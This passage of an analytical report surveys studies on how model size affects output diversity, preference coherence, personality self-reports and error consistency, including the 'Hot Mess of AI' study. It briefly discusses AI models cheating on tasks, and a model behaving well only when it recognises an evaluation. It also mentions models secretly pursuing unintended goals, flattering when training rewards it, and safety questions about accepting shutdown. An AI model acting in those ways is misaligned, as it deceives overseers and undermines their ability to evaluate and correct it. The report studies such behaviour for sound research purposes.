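The next table gives their averages, multiplied by 100, for prompts without examples. Instruct is Meta's post-trained version of Llama 3.1. Tulu 3 is a separate post-training recipe for the same base models, and the Tulu 3 models in the table went through reinforcement learning.

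| Model | Quality | Dissimilarity | Quality-weighted diversity | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 8B | 32.2 | 69.7 | 9.9 | 96.4 |
| Base, 70B | 56.1 | 59.9 | 18.0 | 96.5 |
| Instruct, 8B | 37.3 | 47.9 | 6.0 | 98.1 |
| Instruct, 70B | 69.4 | 29.1 | 11.3 | 97.7 |
| Tulu 3, 8B | 90.7 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 99.1 |
| Tulu 3, 70B | 92.0 | 21.2 | 16.0 | 98.9 |

In all three pairs, the larger model's stories were more similar to each other than the smaller model's were. Quality-weighted diversity still nearly doubled from the small to the large base model, because dissimilarity fell by 14% while quality, which enters the formula twice, rose by 74%.

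Shypula and colleagues compared preference-trained 8B and 70B Tulu 3 models using two training methods and three prompt formats. The 70B model had lower quality-weighted diversity in four of the six comparisons. The 8B model already scored 90.7 for quality, which left little room for improvement. The advantage of larger models in this study may therefore shrink as small models get better at writing acceptable stories.

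Across all the story comparisons, larger models scored higher on quality-weighted diversity (Cohen's d = +0.53) but lower on dissimilarity (-0.20) and lexical diversity (-0.21). Cohen's d divides a difference by the typical spread of the scores, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. The lexical effect is statistically significant but tiny in practice, since no large model differed from its smaller counterpart by as much as one point out of 100. For code, larger models also produced a greater number of different valid programs (+0.26), but smaller models produced more of them per parameter. Lexical diversity in code did not change significantly with size.

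The same study compared base models with preference-tuned models, which are trained on people's preferences or by reinforcement learning. Preference tuning made stories much more alike, with an effect of -4.58 on dissimilarity, far larger than the effect of size. It still raised quality-weighted diversity by 1.53, because many more of the stories were good. Shypula and colleagues found the same pattern in programs. Among valid programs, preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than models trained only on example outputs, but they also produced enough additional valid programs to outweigh the extra duplicates.

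*Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2026) supports this explanation. It defines novelty as a combination of originality and quality and tests models on story completion, poetry and creative uses of tools. Novelty rose with size in OLMo models of 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters and also with post-training, in both cases because quality improved. Switching to a better base model of the same size, by contrast, made outputs more original.

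### Asking for a list

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, compared 18 post-trained open models from four families. They used the same rule for unique answers and the same quality scale as NoveltyBench, but they asked each model to list every answer it could think of, and repeated the request until they had 50 answers. Their main measure, diversity coverage, is

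coverage = total quality of the different answers / (50 × 10)

A model would score 100% if it gave 50 different answers, all of the highest quality. The table shows the number of different answers and the coverage for three model sizes from each family, on 200 prompts from real users.

| Family | Smallest | Medium | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 1B: 42.6, 23.8% | 13B: 29.4, 21.8% | 32B: 30.4, 23.2% |
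| Gemma 3 | 1B: 31.5, 18.7% | 12B: 33.9, 23.4% | 27B: 29.2, 22.2% |
| Qwen | 0.6B: 31.4, 16.7% | 14B: 29.7, 20.4% | 72B: 25.2, 19.5% |
| Llama 3 | 1B: 20.8, 9.7% | 8B: 18.9, 11.5% | 70B: 16.4, 12.0% |

In every family, the largest model gave fewer different answers than the smallest, but its answers were better on average. The first trend lowers coverage and the second raises it. In the Gemma and Qwen families, the medium-sized models had the highest coverage. On a smaller set of prompts written by researchers, Llama 8B and Qwen 14B had the highest coverage in their families. Liu and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models best balance variety and quality.

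This is not a general rule, because OLMo 2 1B had the highest coverage of all 18 models on the user prompts. It gave many different low-quality answers, while the 32B model reached almost the same coverage with fewer but better answers. The Qwen comparison also mixes two generations, since the 72B model is from Qwen2.5 and the others are from Qwen3.

In a list, each answer depends on the answers before it, so these counts do not measure the spread of independent samples. When Liu and colleagues picked a model at random for each prompt and asked for one answer at a time, they got an average of 13.7 different answers out of 50. Asking for lists raised this to 27.8 but lowered average quality from 4.9 to 3.7. This change is larger than the difference between the smallest and largest model in any of the four families.

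The diversity of independent samples depends on the prompt too. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examines an earlier claim that language models give much the same answers to open-ended questions. Across 15 models and 12 topics, it confirms that answers from the same model were very similar under an ordinary prompt, but simple changes to the prompt substantially raised the measured diversity. One change told the model to consider which metaphor most language models would choose and then take a different approach. A comparison of model sizes under one prompt may therefore not hold under another. The paper does not settle whether the more diverse answers were as good.

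### Tasks with a known correct spread

The correct spread is known when a model is asked to draw numbers from a stated distribution, unlike when it is asked to write stories. In *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023) asked models for random numbers between 0 and 1, where each tenth of the range should get 10% of the draws. They computed the probability each model gave to each of the 100 two-digit decimals, so their results contain no sampling noise. Their error measure is the sum of the differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, scaled so that a randomly chosen distribution has an average error of 100%.

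Among four LLaMa base models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, the larger ones generally came closer to the correct distribution up to 30 billion, but the 65B model was slightly worse than the 30B one. Only the 30B and 65B models got the error below 10%, and they needed at least one example draw in the prompt. All four models struggled with the harder task of drawing sentences from a small grammar with stated probabilities.

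Renda and colleagues also tested Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMa-7B trained on examples to follow instructions. More of its outputs were in the requested format, but their distribution was further from the correct one. A developer who checked only whether each output was acceptable would prefer Alpaca, even though it was worse at the task.

Whether a lower error means more or less spread depends on the distribution the prompt asks for. To produce evenly distributed numbers, a model has to spread its probability evenly. If the prompt asks for zeros 75% of the time and ones 25% of the time, the correct within-prompt variance is 0.1875, so a model that produces each digit half the time, with a variance of 0.25, is too variable. In the main tests, the larger base models matched the stated distribution more closely, as the theory of pretraining would predict, and did not simply become narrower.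 This evidence comes from one family of models from 2023.

Later post-trained models can still give too narrow a range of answers. Zhang and colleagues show five answers in which GPT-4o pretends to roll a 20-sided die and gets 14, 17, 15, 17 and 13. Five rolls of a fair die would span a range this narrow only about 1% of the time.

### Variation that remains within one model

Models that often repeat themselves still vary from one sample to the next. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* measures this variation by sampling 12 models 100 times on each of 10 prompts, all asking for creative uses of a plastic bottle. Repeated sampling accounted for about 11% of the variance in originality and 34% of the variance in the number of ideas, while the choice of model accounted for 41% and 51%, respectively.

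The share for originality probably understates how much individual ideas vary. Each response listed 48 ideas on average, and its score was the mean of their scores, which evens out many of the differences between ideas.

Variation between responses also affects how often a model produces something exceptional. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average originality but produced only 35 of the responses in the top 1%, while Grok 4.1, which ranked third in average originality, produced 66.

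This experiment can't isolate the effect of size because the paper gives parameter counts for only six of the 12 models, and the models also differ in training and default sampling settings. Repetition did not follow size in any obvious way. Certain phrases recurred in 64% of Gemma 3 27B's outputs, while 99.5% of the ideas from GPT-5.1 were unique.

### From texts to a particular behavior

In the example of African capitals, answering "Nairobi" became more variable even though the answers as a whole became less diverse. The number of different answers fell from eight to five. The rate of wrong answers fell from 50% to zero, so the within-prompt variance of giving a wrong answer fell from 0.25 to zero. But the rate of answering "Nairobi" rose from 20% to 40%, so its variance rose from 0.16 to 0.24.

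A diversity measure gives the variance of a behavior only if it classifies outputs by whether they show that behavior. The share of pairs of outputs from the same prompt that differ is then twice the within-prompt variance. Each has the same value whether the behavior appears in 1% of outputs or 99%.

Counts of unique answers are also insensitive to rare behaviors. Suppose all outputs with some behavior count as one answer, with a total probability of 1%. The chance of seeing that answer at least once in ten samples is 1 - 0.99^10, or 9.6%, so it adds only about 0.1 to the expected number of different answers. The count for Gemma 2 fell by 2.63 between the 2B and 27B models, but we can't tell from this drop whether a behavior with a rate of 1% disappeared.

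Quality filters discard programs that crash and give little weight to bad answers, but an evaluator may want to count those outputs. A model's good outputs can become more diverse while it fails in fewer ways or in the same ways as before.

Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, asked models from eight families for solutions to climate change, using 64 wordings and 50 samples for each. They used the same answers to measure both diversity, as semantic spread, and particular behaviors, as how often each of 48 topics came up. For each topic, they estimated how the log-odds of a mention differed among a base model of about 8 billion parameters, a post-trained model of similar size and a larger post-trained model. These estimates show which topics become more or less common after post-training. The study included no large base models, so it can't show how size affects the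 answers before post-training.

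## Do larger models make steadier choices and self-reports?

Some questions force a model to answer with a single letter or number. Each possible answer is a behavior, and asking the same question repeatedly gives an estimate of each answer's per-prompt rate and variance. Researchers have used such questions to study which outcomes models choose, which values they express and how they rate their own personalities. Larger models usually change their answers less in these studies. However, most of the studies reorder or reword the questions between answers, so they measure between-prompt variance more than variance across repeated answers to one prompt.

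### Pairwise choices and fitted utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' choices fit a consistent ranking. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They asked 23 post-trained models which of two outcomes they preferred, and the models had to answer "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, usually sampling each prompt ten times at temperature 1, and combined the answers to estimate the probability that a model chooses one outcome over the other.

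They then fitted a utility model, which gives each outcome a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The predicted probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ_x - μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the square root equals 1, a gap of 1 between the means predicts that the model chooses x 84% of the time, and a gap of 3 predicts 99.9%. If one set of utilities also predicts choices on pairs left out of the fit, the model's choices follow a common ranking.

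The utilities predicted choices better in larger models. Decisiveness, the average confidence of a model's choices, also rose. Confidence is lowest at a combined probability of 50% and highest near 0% or 100%. Preference cycles, in which a model chooses x over y, y over z and z over x, became rarer and fell below 1% in the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues plotted decisiveness and cycles against scores on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, so these two trends also reflect differences in data and post-training.

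A model that chose at random would produce cycles in 25% of triads. Sampling noise can produce cycles even when a model's ranking is perfectly consistent. If such a model picks the higher-ranked outcome 90% of the time in every pair, sampling one answer per pair produces cycles in 9% of triads. At 99%, it produces cycles in about 1% of triads. A fall in cycles can therefore come from steadier answers, a more consistent ranking or both.

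### Decisiveness and the order of the options

Decisiveness combines answers to two prompts that list the options in different orders, so it does not measure how much a model's answers vary when it gets the same prompt repeatedly.

| Model | Chooses kayak when listed first | Chooses kayak when listed second | Combined rate | Average within-prompt variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the kayak | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
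| Always picks "A" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| Picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

The second and third models are equally indecisive by this measure, although one gives the same letter every time and the other picks a letter at random. If a smaller model always picks "A" and a larger one always picks the kayak, decisiveness rises from 50% to 100% while the within-prompt variance stays at zero.

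Mazeika and colleagues report that order effects of this kind become rarer in larger models. In five low-confidence comparisons sampled for each model, GPT-4o often favored "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favored "B". They interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when forced to choose, because averaging over both orders made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices. That is a good reason to average when estimating a ranking. But with averaging, some of the rise in decisiveness comes from answers agreeing across the two orders, and the published trend doesn't show how much.

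Their other tests also compare answers to different prompts, since cycles and the fit of the utility model both depend on choices from many pairs. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the fitted utilities changed little when the researchers translated the questions, reworded them or relabeled the options. Agreement was weaker between forced choices and open-ended answers. When asked, for example, which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time.

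Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, show how much order effects can contribute to such trends. They asked 20 models to choose between two tasks and then start the chosen one. On Quora-style questions, cycles became rarer as models scored higher on a general capability index, with a correlation of -0.67. Excluding the models that most strongly favored one position weakened the correlation to -0.60. For professional tasks, the correlation after the same exclusion was only -0.25, not distinguishable from zero with 13 models.

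Wang and colleagues consider the results for all models more representative, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. This is reasonable for measuring coherence, but it doesn't isolate sampling variance. They also found that preference strength still rose with capability after they statistically removed position bias (correlations of 0.51 for questions and 0.55 for tasks). They estimated it from choices across many different pairs, so it doesn't measure variation across repeated samples either.

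### Better and worse versions of one outcome

In *Incoherent Values?* (June 2026), Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar replied to *Utility Engineering*. They argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is too easy a test, because coherent values should also predict choices between new outcomes. For example, a model that chooses A over B should also choose an improved version of A over B.

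To test this, the researchers turned outcomes from the earlier study into "ladders" of seven tiers that differ in one property, such as a recession that ranges from very deep to very mild. Another model, GPT-5.5, checked the order of the tiers, and 100 of 146 ladders passed. The researchers then compared every tier with the same 30 outside statements, using 20 trials per comparison, ten in each order, at temperature 0. Each pairing of a ladder with a statement gave seven win rates, which should never fall from one tier to the next. The main score, strict monotonicity, is the share of these seven-point curves that never fall.

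On average, only 59.5% of curves passed. The table gives the results for models tested both with and without reasoning before the answer.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Within the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning affected consistency more than size did. It raised scores by 17 to 33 percentage points, and Nano with reasoning scored higher than the full model without it. Mini scored highest in both modes, so consistency did not rise steadily with size. Llama 3.1 8B, without reasoning, passed 60.0% of the time, about the same as the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation may make small models more coherent, but they didn't test this. Reasoning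 helped two of the other three models much less, and it made GLM-4.5 less consistent.

When choosing directly between two tiers of one ladder, post-trained models picked the better tier at least 90.8% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 99% of the time, so the failures were not due to models misunderstanding the ladders. A model may therefore choose a mild recession over a deep one but, when each is paired with the same third outcome, choose the deep recession and reject the mild one.

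This can happen even if the model answers each comparison consistently. Suppose two models compare each of a ladder's seven tiers with the same outside statement. The table shows how often each model chooses the ladder's version.

| Tier | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive model | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hesitant model | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |

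The decisive model has no within-prompt variance but fails the test because tier 3 wins and tier 4 loses, while the hesitant model passes with an average within-prompt variance of 0.21. Each tier appears in a separate prompt with its own log-odds, so training can push all of these log-odds far from zero without making their signs agree with the order of the tiers.

Temperature 0 sharpens this contrast. If the log-odds of a choice are +0.1 at tier 3 and -0.1 at tier 4, sampling at temperature 1 gives rates of 52.5% and 47.5%, while greedy decoding gives 100% and 0%. Ajayi and colleagues observe that models commit firmly on each trial, but greedy decoding nearly guarantees this when the prompt is fixed. Their study is good evidence of inconsistency across prompts, but it cannot show whether larger models would give steadier answers at temperature 1.

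A model can also score well without responding to the tiers. A curve passes as long as the win rate never falls, which includes cases where the ladder's version always wins or always loses. The average curves for Claude Opus 4.6 were unusually flat, which may help explain its high score. The base version of GLM-4.5 passed only 10.1% of the time, although 87.4% of its curves had a statistically significant trend. The researchers scored this model from its exact probabilities, which almost never tie, so even tiny reversals made a curve fail. Its low score is therefore weak evidence that base models are less coherent.

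The two studies are compatible. A random triad of outcomes may combine a kayak, a recession and an asteroid impact, and even a rough ranking can order these without a cycle. Neighboring tiers of a ladder are much closer together, so small changes in wording are more likely to reverse a choice. In the ladder study, a tier's position helped predict held-out choices in 95.1% of ladders. The models' choices therefore generally followed the ladders' order, but many choices between neighboring tiers went against it.

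### Personality questionnaires

Personality questionnaires offer more answers than a forced choice, usually on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) used their PERSIST test suite to give two of these questionnaires to 25 open models with 1 to 685 billion parameters, and collected more than 2 million responses. One questionnaire measures five broad traits, such as agreeableness, and the other measures three "dark" traits, such as psychopathy.

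Each model answered every question 250 times. The standard deviation of its ratings, averaged across questions, fell as models got larger but stayed above 0.3 even in models with more than 400 billion parameters. A model that answers 5 nine times in ten and 4 the rest of the time has a standard deviation of 0.3. An average of 0.3 could also come from ratings that never change on most questions and vary widely on a few.

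This standard deviation measures variation across question orders, not across repeated answers to one prompt. The main tests used temperature 0, and each run put the questions in a different random order. The models answered one question at a time, with the earlier questions and answers still in the conversation, so the text before a given question differed between runs. Without that history, reordering had no effect. Larger models may therefore be steadier partly because the preceding conversation influences them less.

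Tosato and colleagues tested rewording and conversation history separately. Paraphrasing the questions made ratings more variable than reordering alone in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, but made no clear difference in the 19 smaller models. Including earlier answers made the smaller models less consistent and the four larger ones more consistent. Four large models are too few to establish a general rule, but the results suggest that larger size makes ratings steadier under some changes to a prompt and not others.

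Larger models also gave more extreme ratings. They rated themselves higher on desirable traits and lower on undesirable ones, often outside the usual human range. Ratings near the end of a scale have less room to vary. Tosato and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of the steadiness.

Steady ratings may also be weak evidence of personality. A model that answers 4 to every question is perfectly consistent, even when two questions describe opposite traits. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compares answers to statements describing a trait with answers to statements describing its opposite. It attributes most differences between models on a 300-item questionnaire to such answering habits rather than to traits.

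An earlier study by several of the same researchers found more favorable results for larger models. In *Personality at Scale* (2024), Tosato, Lemay and colleagues tested Llama, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models at temperature 0, with 100 random question orders. When told to act as a helpful assistant, larger models gave steadier and more socially desirable answers. This pattern did not hold when the prompt described a person with a mental illness. For the depression persona, the variance of neuroticism scores fell and then rose as model size increased. For the schizophrenia persona, it rose sharply at around 32 billion parameters.

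In both studies, larger models acting as an assistant varied less across question orders, though the later study emphasizes the remaining variation more. The results for other personas suggest that this steadiness is partly specific to the assistant role, which post-training reinforces, so evaluators should not assume it extends to every role a user might request.

### Repeating exactly the same question

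PERSIST includes one measure that relates to a single prompt. Tosato and colleagues recorded the probability a model gave to its chosen rating and calculated the perplexity, here one divided by that probability. Variation across question orders fell as model size increased, but perplexity had no detectable correlation with size. Perplexity should also have fallen if larger models gave their chosen ratings higher probabilities, so this result counts against the idea that their self-reports would be steadier under repeated sampling.

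Perplexity is less useful when a model reasons before answering. Suppose the reasoning leads to a rating of 4 in half of the samples and 5 in the other half, and the model then gives the chosen rating a probability of 99% each time. The perplexity is only 1.01, but the ratings have a variance of about 0.25. PERSIST found a similar pattern when models reasoned first. Ratings varied more in most models, but perplexity fell in the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 families. These tests used temperature 0.6 and also changed the question order, so they don't show how much of the added variability came from repeated sampling.

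The clearest evidence on fixed prompts comes from questions with a correct answer. For *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues asked models each question from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, ten times at each of three temperatures. They counted a question as consistent if the model chose the same option at least nine times. The table gives the share of consistent questions.

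| Model | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.1 2B, base | 24% | 7% | 3% |
| Granite 3.1 8B, base | 63% | 28% | 11% |
| Granite 3.1 8B, post-trained | 78% | 57% | 44% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 53% | 25% | 11% |
| Llama 3 8B, post-trained | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, post-trained | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, post-trained | 96% | 91% | 87% |

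The larger models were much more consistent, especially at higher temperatures. The two Granite base models come from the same release, and the larger one was more consistent at every temperature. Post-training also raised consistency at temperature 1 from 11% to 44% or 50% in the 8B models. Llama 3.3 70B belongs to a later release than the 8B Llama, so its advantage is not due to size alone.

Larger models also answer more questions correctly, but this doesn't fully explain the difference, because Llama 3.3 70B was steadier than the post-trained Llama 3 8B even when it was wrong. At temperature 1, the 70B model consistently chose the same wrong option on about 80% of the questions it got wrong. The 8B model did so on about 19% of the questions it got wrong.

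This supports the claim that larger models give steadier answers to fixed multiple-choice questions, but the claim is harder to extend to preferences and self-reports. Training on factual text favors one answer to a factual question, whereas people give many different answers when asked what they value or how talkative they are. A larger base model that matched this variety would vary its answers too.

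Studies that repeat opinion questions mostly test models of unknown size. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), models answered two survey measures as the same simulated person ten times at temperature 0.2. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.97 on both measures, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 and 0.77. This is consistent with smaller models being less steady, but the three models come from different developers and the temperature was low. Some strong models also vary about as much as people do. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), Grok 4.20 with reasoning answered as each of 27 simulated people 20 times. Its test-retest reliability was 0.79, compared with 0.78 for human respondents.

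Post-training can also make the values in longer answers more consistent. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared base and post-trained versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They sampled ten long answers to each of a set of moral dilemmas at temperature 0.9 and ranked the values by how early they appeared in each answer. The rankings agreed more after post-training. However, they correlated only weakly with rankings based on the same models' short, forced-choice answers, so those short answers are a poor predictor of which values a model will put first in a long one.

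## Do larger models fail more consistently?

A model that answers a question wrongly may give the same wrong answer every time, or it may get the question right on the next try. Larger models make fewer mistakes, so comparing their mistakes with those of smaller models requires separating how often a model fails from how consistently it fails. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to do this with a ratio they call error-incoherence. They wanted to know whether very capable AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing a goal nobody intended, or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

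### Error-incoherence

Error-incoherence uses a standard way of splitting error in statistics:

average error = squared bias + variance

The error of one answer is its squared distance from the target, such as the correct answer. Squared bias is the squared distance between the model's average answer and the target, and variance is the average squared distance between single answers and the model's average. Statisticians usually take these averages over many models trained on different data. Hägele and colleagues take them over many answers from one trained model. Then

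error-incoherence = total variance over all questions / total error over all questions

It is zero if the model gives the same answer every time it is asked a given question, so that all its errors are consistent. It is one if the average answer is exactly right and all the error comes from scatter around that average.

Error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, can rise even when variance falls. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.20, and a larger one has a squared bias of 0.10 and a variance of 0.12. Total error drops from 0.50 to 0.22, and variance drops by 40%. But squared bias drops by two thirds, so error-incoherence rises from 40% to 55%.

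When each response either fails or succeeds and the target is never to fail, a model that fails on a prompt with probability p has an average error of p, a squared bias of p² and a variance of p(1 - p). Over many prompts, error-incoherence is therefore the average within-prompt variance divided by the overall failure rate. This equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure would become a success if someone ran the same prompt again.

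In the earlier example, two models both cheat on 5% of attempts. The even model, which cheats at the same rate on every prompt, has an error-incoherence of 95%, while the all-or-nothing model has an error-incoherence of zero. If training cuts the even model's cheating to 1% on every prompt, its error-incoherence rises to 99%, although its within-prompt variance falls from 0.0475 to 0.0099. Any rare failure that is equally likely on every prompt has an error-incoherence close to 100%.

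Multiple-choice answers need a version of the formula that handles several options. For their main results, Hägele and colleagues measured bias and variance with the KL divergence instead of squared distance. They found similar trends with squared differences between the probabilities of the options.

### How the study collected its samples

The study tested three commercial reasoning models (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and the open Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters. The models answered questions from MMLU and from GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. They also worked as agents on the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, where the target was to pass every automatic test. A fourth test asked about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept being shut down, and the target was the answer that the question writers had labeled as safe.

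Each model answered each question at least 30 times. On the safety questions and SWE-bench, the researchers repeated the same prompt. On MMLU and GPQA, they used ten different sets of example questions in the prompt and drew three answers with each set. The variance on these two benchmarks therefore includes both the variation between answers to the same prompt and the effect of changing the examples, and the published ratio does not separate them.

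Thirty samples gave stable results when averaged over a whole benchmark, though not necessarily for single questions. They are also too few to find rare failures on a given prompt. A failure that occurs 1% of the time has a 74% chance of not appearing in 30 samples.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them and divided them into equal groups. In every setting they tested, error-incoherence was higher for questions with longer reasoning. On SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions the agent took. On open-ended versions of the safety questions, which had no single target answer, the meaning of the answers varied more when the reasoning was longer.

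However, models also reason longer about harder questions, and a model that can't solve a problem may guess, which makes its answers vary. To control for differences between questions, the researchers split the answers to each question at that question's median reasoning length. The longer half still had much higher error-incoherence, while accuracy was similar in both halves.

This comparison rules out one explanation but leaves others. A question may have one answer that a short argument supports and several that need a long argument. Longer reasoning would then lead to more varied answers whichever model was used. A model may also reason longer on runs where it has already made an early mistake.

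Changing the reasoning budget, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers, came closer to testing cause and effect. Larger budgets made the models more accurate on GPQA and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. So although long reasoning is a good warning sign that an error may be inconsistent, there is little evidence that asking a model to reason longer makes its errors less consistent.

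### Error-incoherence and model size

Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long Qwen3 32B reasoned about them, as a measure of difficulty, and compared Qwen3 models of different sizes within each group. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

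The difference came from the variance. If squared bias falls in proportion to N^(-a) as the number of parameters N grows, and variance falls in proportion to N^(-b), then

variance / squared bias is proportional to N^(a - b)

and error-incoherence rises with size whenever a is greater than b. Bias fell at about the same rate in all groups. Variance fell quickly on easy questions but slowly on hard ones, where it became the larger obstacle to accuracy. The grouping may exaggerate this pattern. If Qwen3 32B reasons longest where its own answers are least settled, the hardest group will contain the questions on which the largest model happens to vary most. Reasoning lengths did correlate across the different sizes, which limits the problem but does not remove it.

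Qwen3 showed a similar result on GPQA. The researchers also tested Gemma 3 and Llama 3, which are not reasoning models and had to be prompted to reason step by step. In Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five difficulty groups and rose slightly in the hardest. In Llama 3, it did not rise with size even on the hardest MMLU questions. Across the Qwen3 results, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than size did.

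Critics objected that the study emphasized the cases where error-incoherence rose with model size, even though it fell or stayed about the same in most of the experiments. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, replied that the balance depends on how much weight each experiment gets, and counted a clear rise in two of the three main settings and mixed results in the third, Qwen3 on MMLU.

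One of those two settings is a survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked the same list by coherence, meaning how well a single consistent goal explains each one's behavior. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. This is evidence about people's impressions, and the survey did not measure any model's errors.

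The other is an experiment with very small networks, from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters. Hägele and colleagues wrote a simple program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables by repeatedly taking a small step downhill. They recorded 20,000 of its paths and trained the networks to predict each next step, written out as digits. They then had each network generate 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, and measured how far it ended from the lowest point.

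Larger networks ended closer to the target. As size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so error-incoherence rose. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. But the networks always output the most likely digit, so two runs from the same starting point should have ended in the same place. The variance is the spread across starting points, which corresponds to between-prompt variance in a language model. A network that made a different but consistent mistake from each starting point would also have high variance.

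The comparisons of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 are therefore the most direct evidence about size. Errors on easy questions become more consistent in larger models in these comparisons, but errors on hard questions show no reliable trend. The researchers now describe their results in roughly the same way. The paper's revised abstract calls the effect of scale "experiment dependent", and a heading in the revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues calls the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent". However, the caption of the paper's main figure on size still describes larger systems as "often more incoherent".

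Pinhanez and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B repeated its wrong answers more often than the older 8B model did. This fits the trend on easy questions, because MMLU questions are fairly easy for a 70B model.

### Averaging several answers

Inconsistent errors have one practical advantage, which is that averaging reduces them. The average of E independent answers has the same bias as a single answer, but its variance is

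variance of one answer / E

Hägele and colleagues drew 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, and in each answer the model gave a probability for every option. They averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32 answers and compared the groups. Variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers in a group, and bias stayed the same.

The larger model in the example above has a squared bias of 0.10 and a variance of 0.12.

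| Answers averaged | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 55% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 23% |
| 32 | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.104 | 4% |

Most of the benefit of averaging comes from the first few answers, and no number of answers brings the error below 0.10. Averaging also requires answers that software can combine and a task that the model can repeat. An agent that has already deleted a database or sent a payment can't go back and average that action with others.

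### What the ratio implies about goals

Hägele and colleagues take their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal that developers did not train for. Critics replied that "incoherent" implies much more than the ratio measures. The word usually describes an agent that can't follow a plan or works against itself. A model with a squared bias of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001 has an error-incoherence of 99.9%, but its errors are tiny and it might carry out long plans very well. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything has an error-incoherence of zero.

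The researchers accepted part of this criticism. Sohl-Dickstein said they had written the first version of the blog post too hastily, and they revised it to make clear that the ratio describes the composition of a model's errors. It does not measure how often the model fails or how consistent its successful runs are. Both the blog post and the paper now call this ratio "error-incoherence" or "error incoherence".

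Sohl-Dickstein defended the broader argument, saying that developers work hard to reduce a model's total error but put little pressure on how that error divides into bias and variance. Finding out which part dominates in a very capable but imperfect model therefore requires measurement, and trends in small models have often held in large ones. A model that secretly pursued the wrong goal would repeatedly reach the same unwanted outcome, which the method would count as bias.

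That last point holds only for prompts in the test. A model that behaves well whenever it recognizes an evaluation would show no such bias until it met a situation it treated as real. The choice of tasks also limits the argument. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks had no meaningful mismatch between what training rewarded and what the developers wanted. Where there is a mismatch, they expect bias to make up most of the error as models improve, because training then teaches the unwanted behavior directly. The same prediction follows from the theory of reinforcement learning. The study's results on exam questions are therefore weak evidence of how consistently models cheat or flatter when training rewards it.

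### Repeated runs of the same agent

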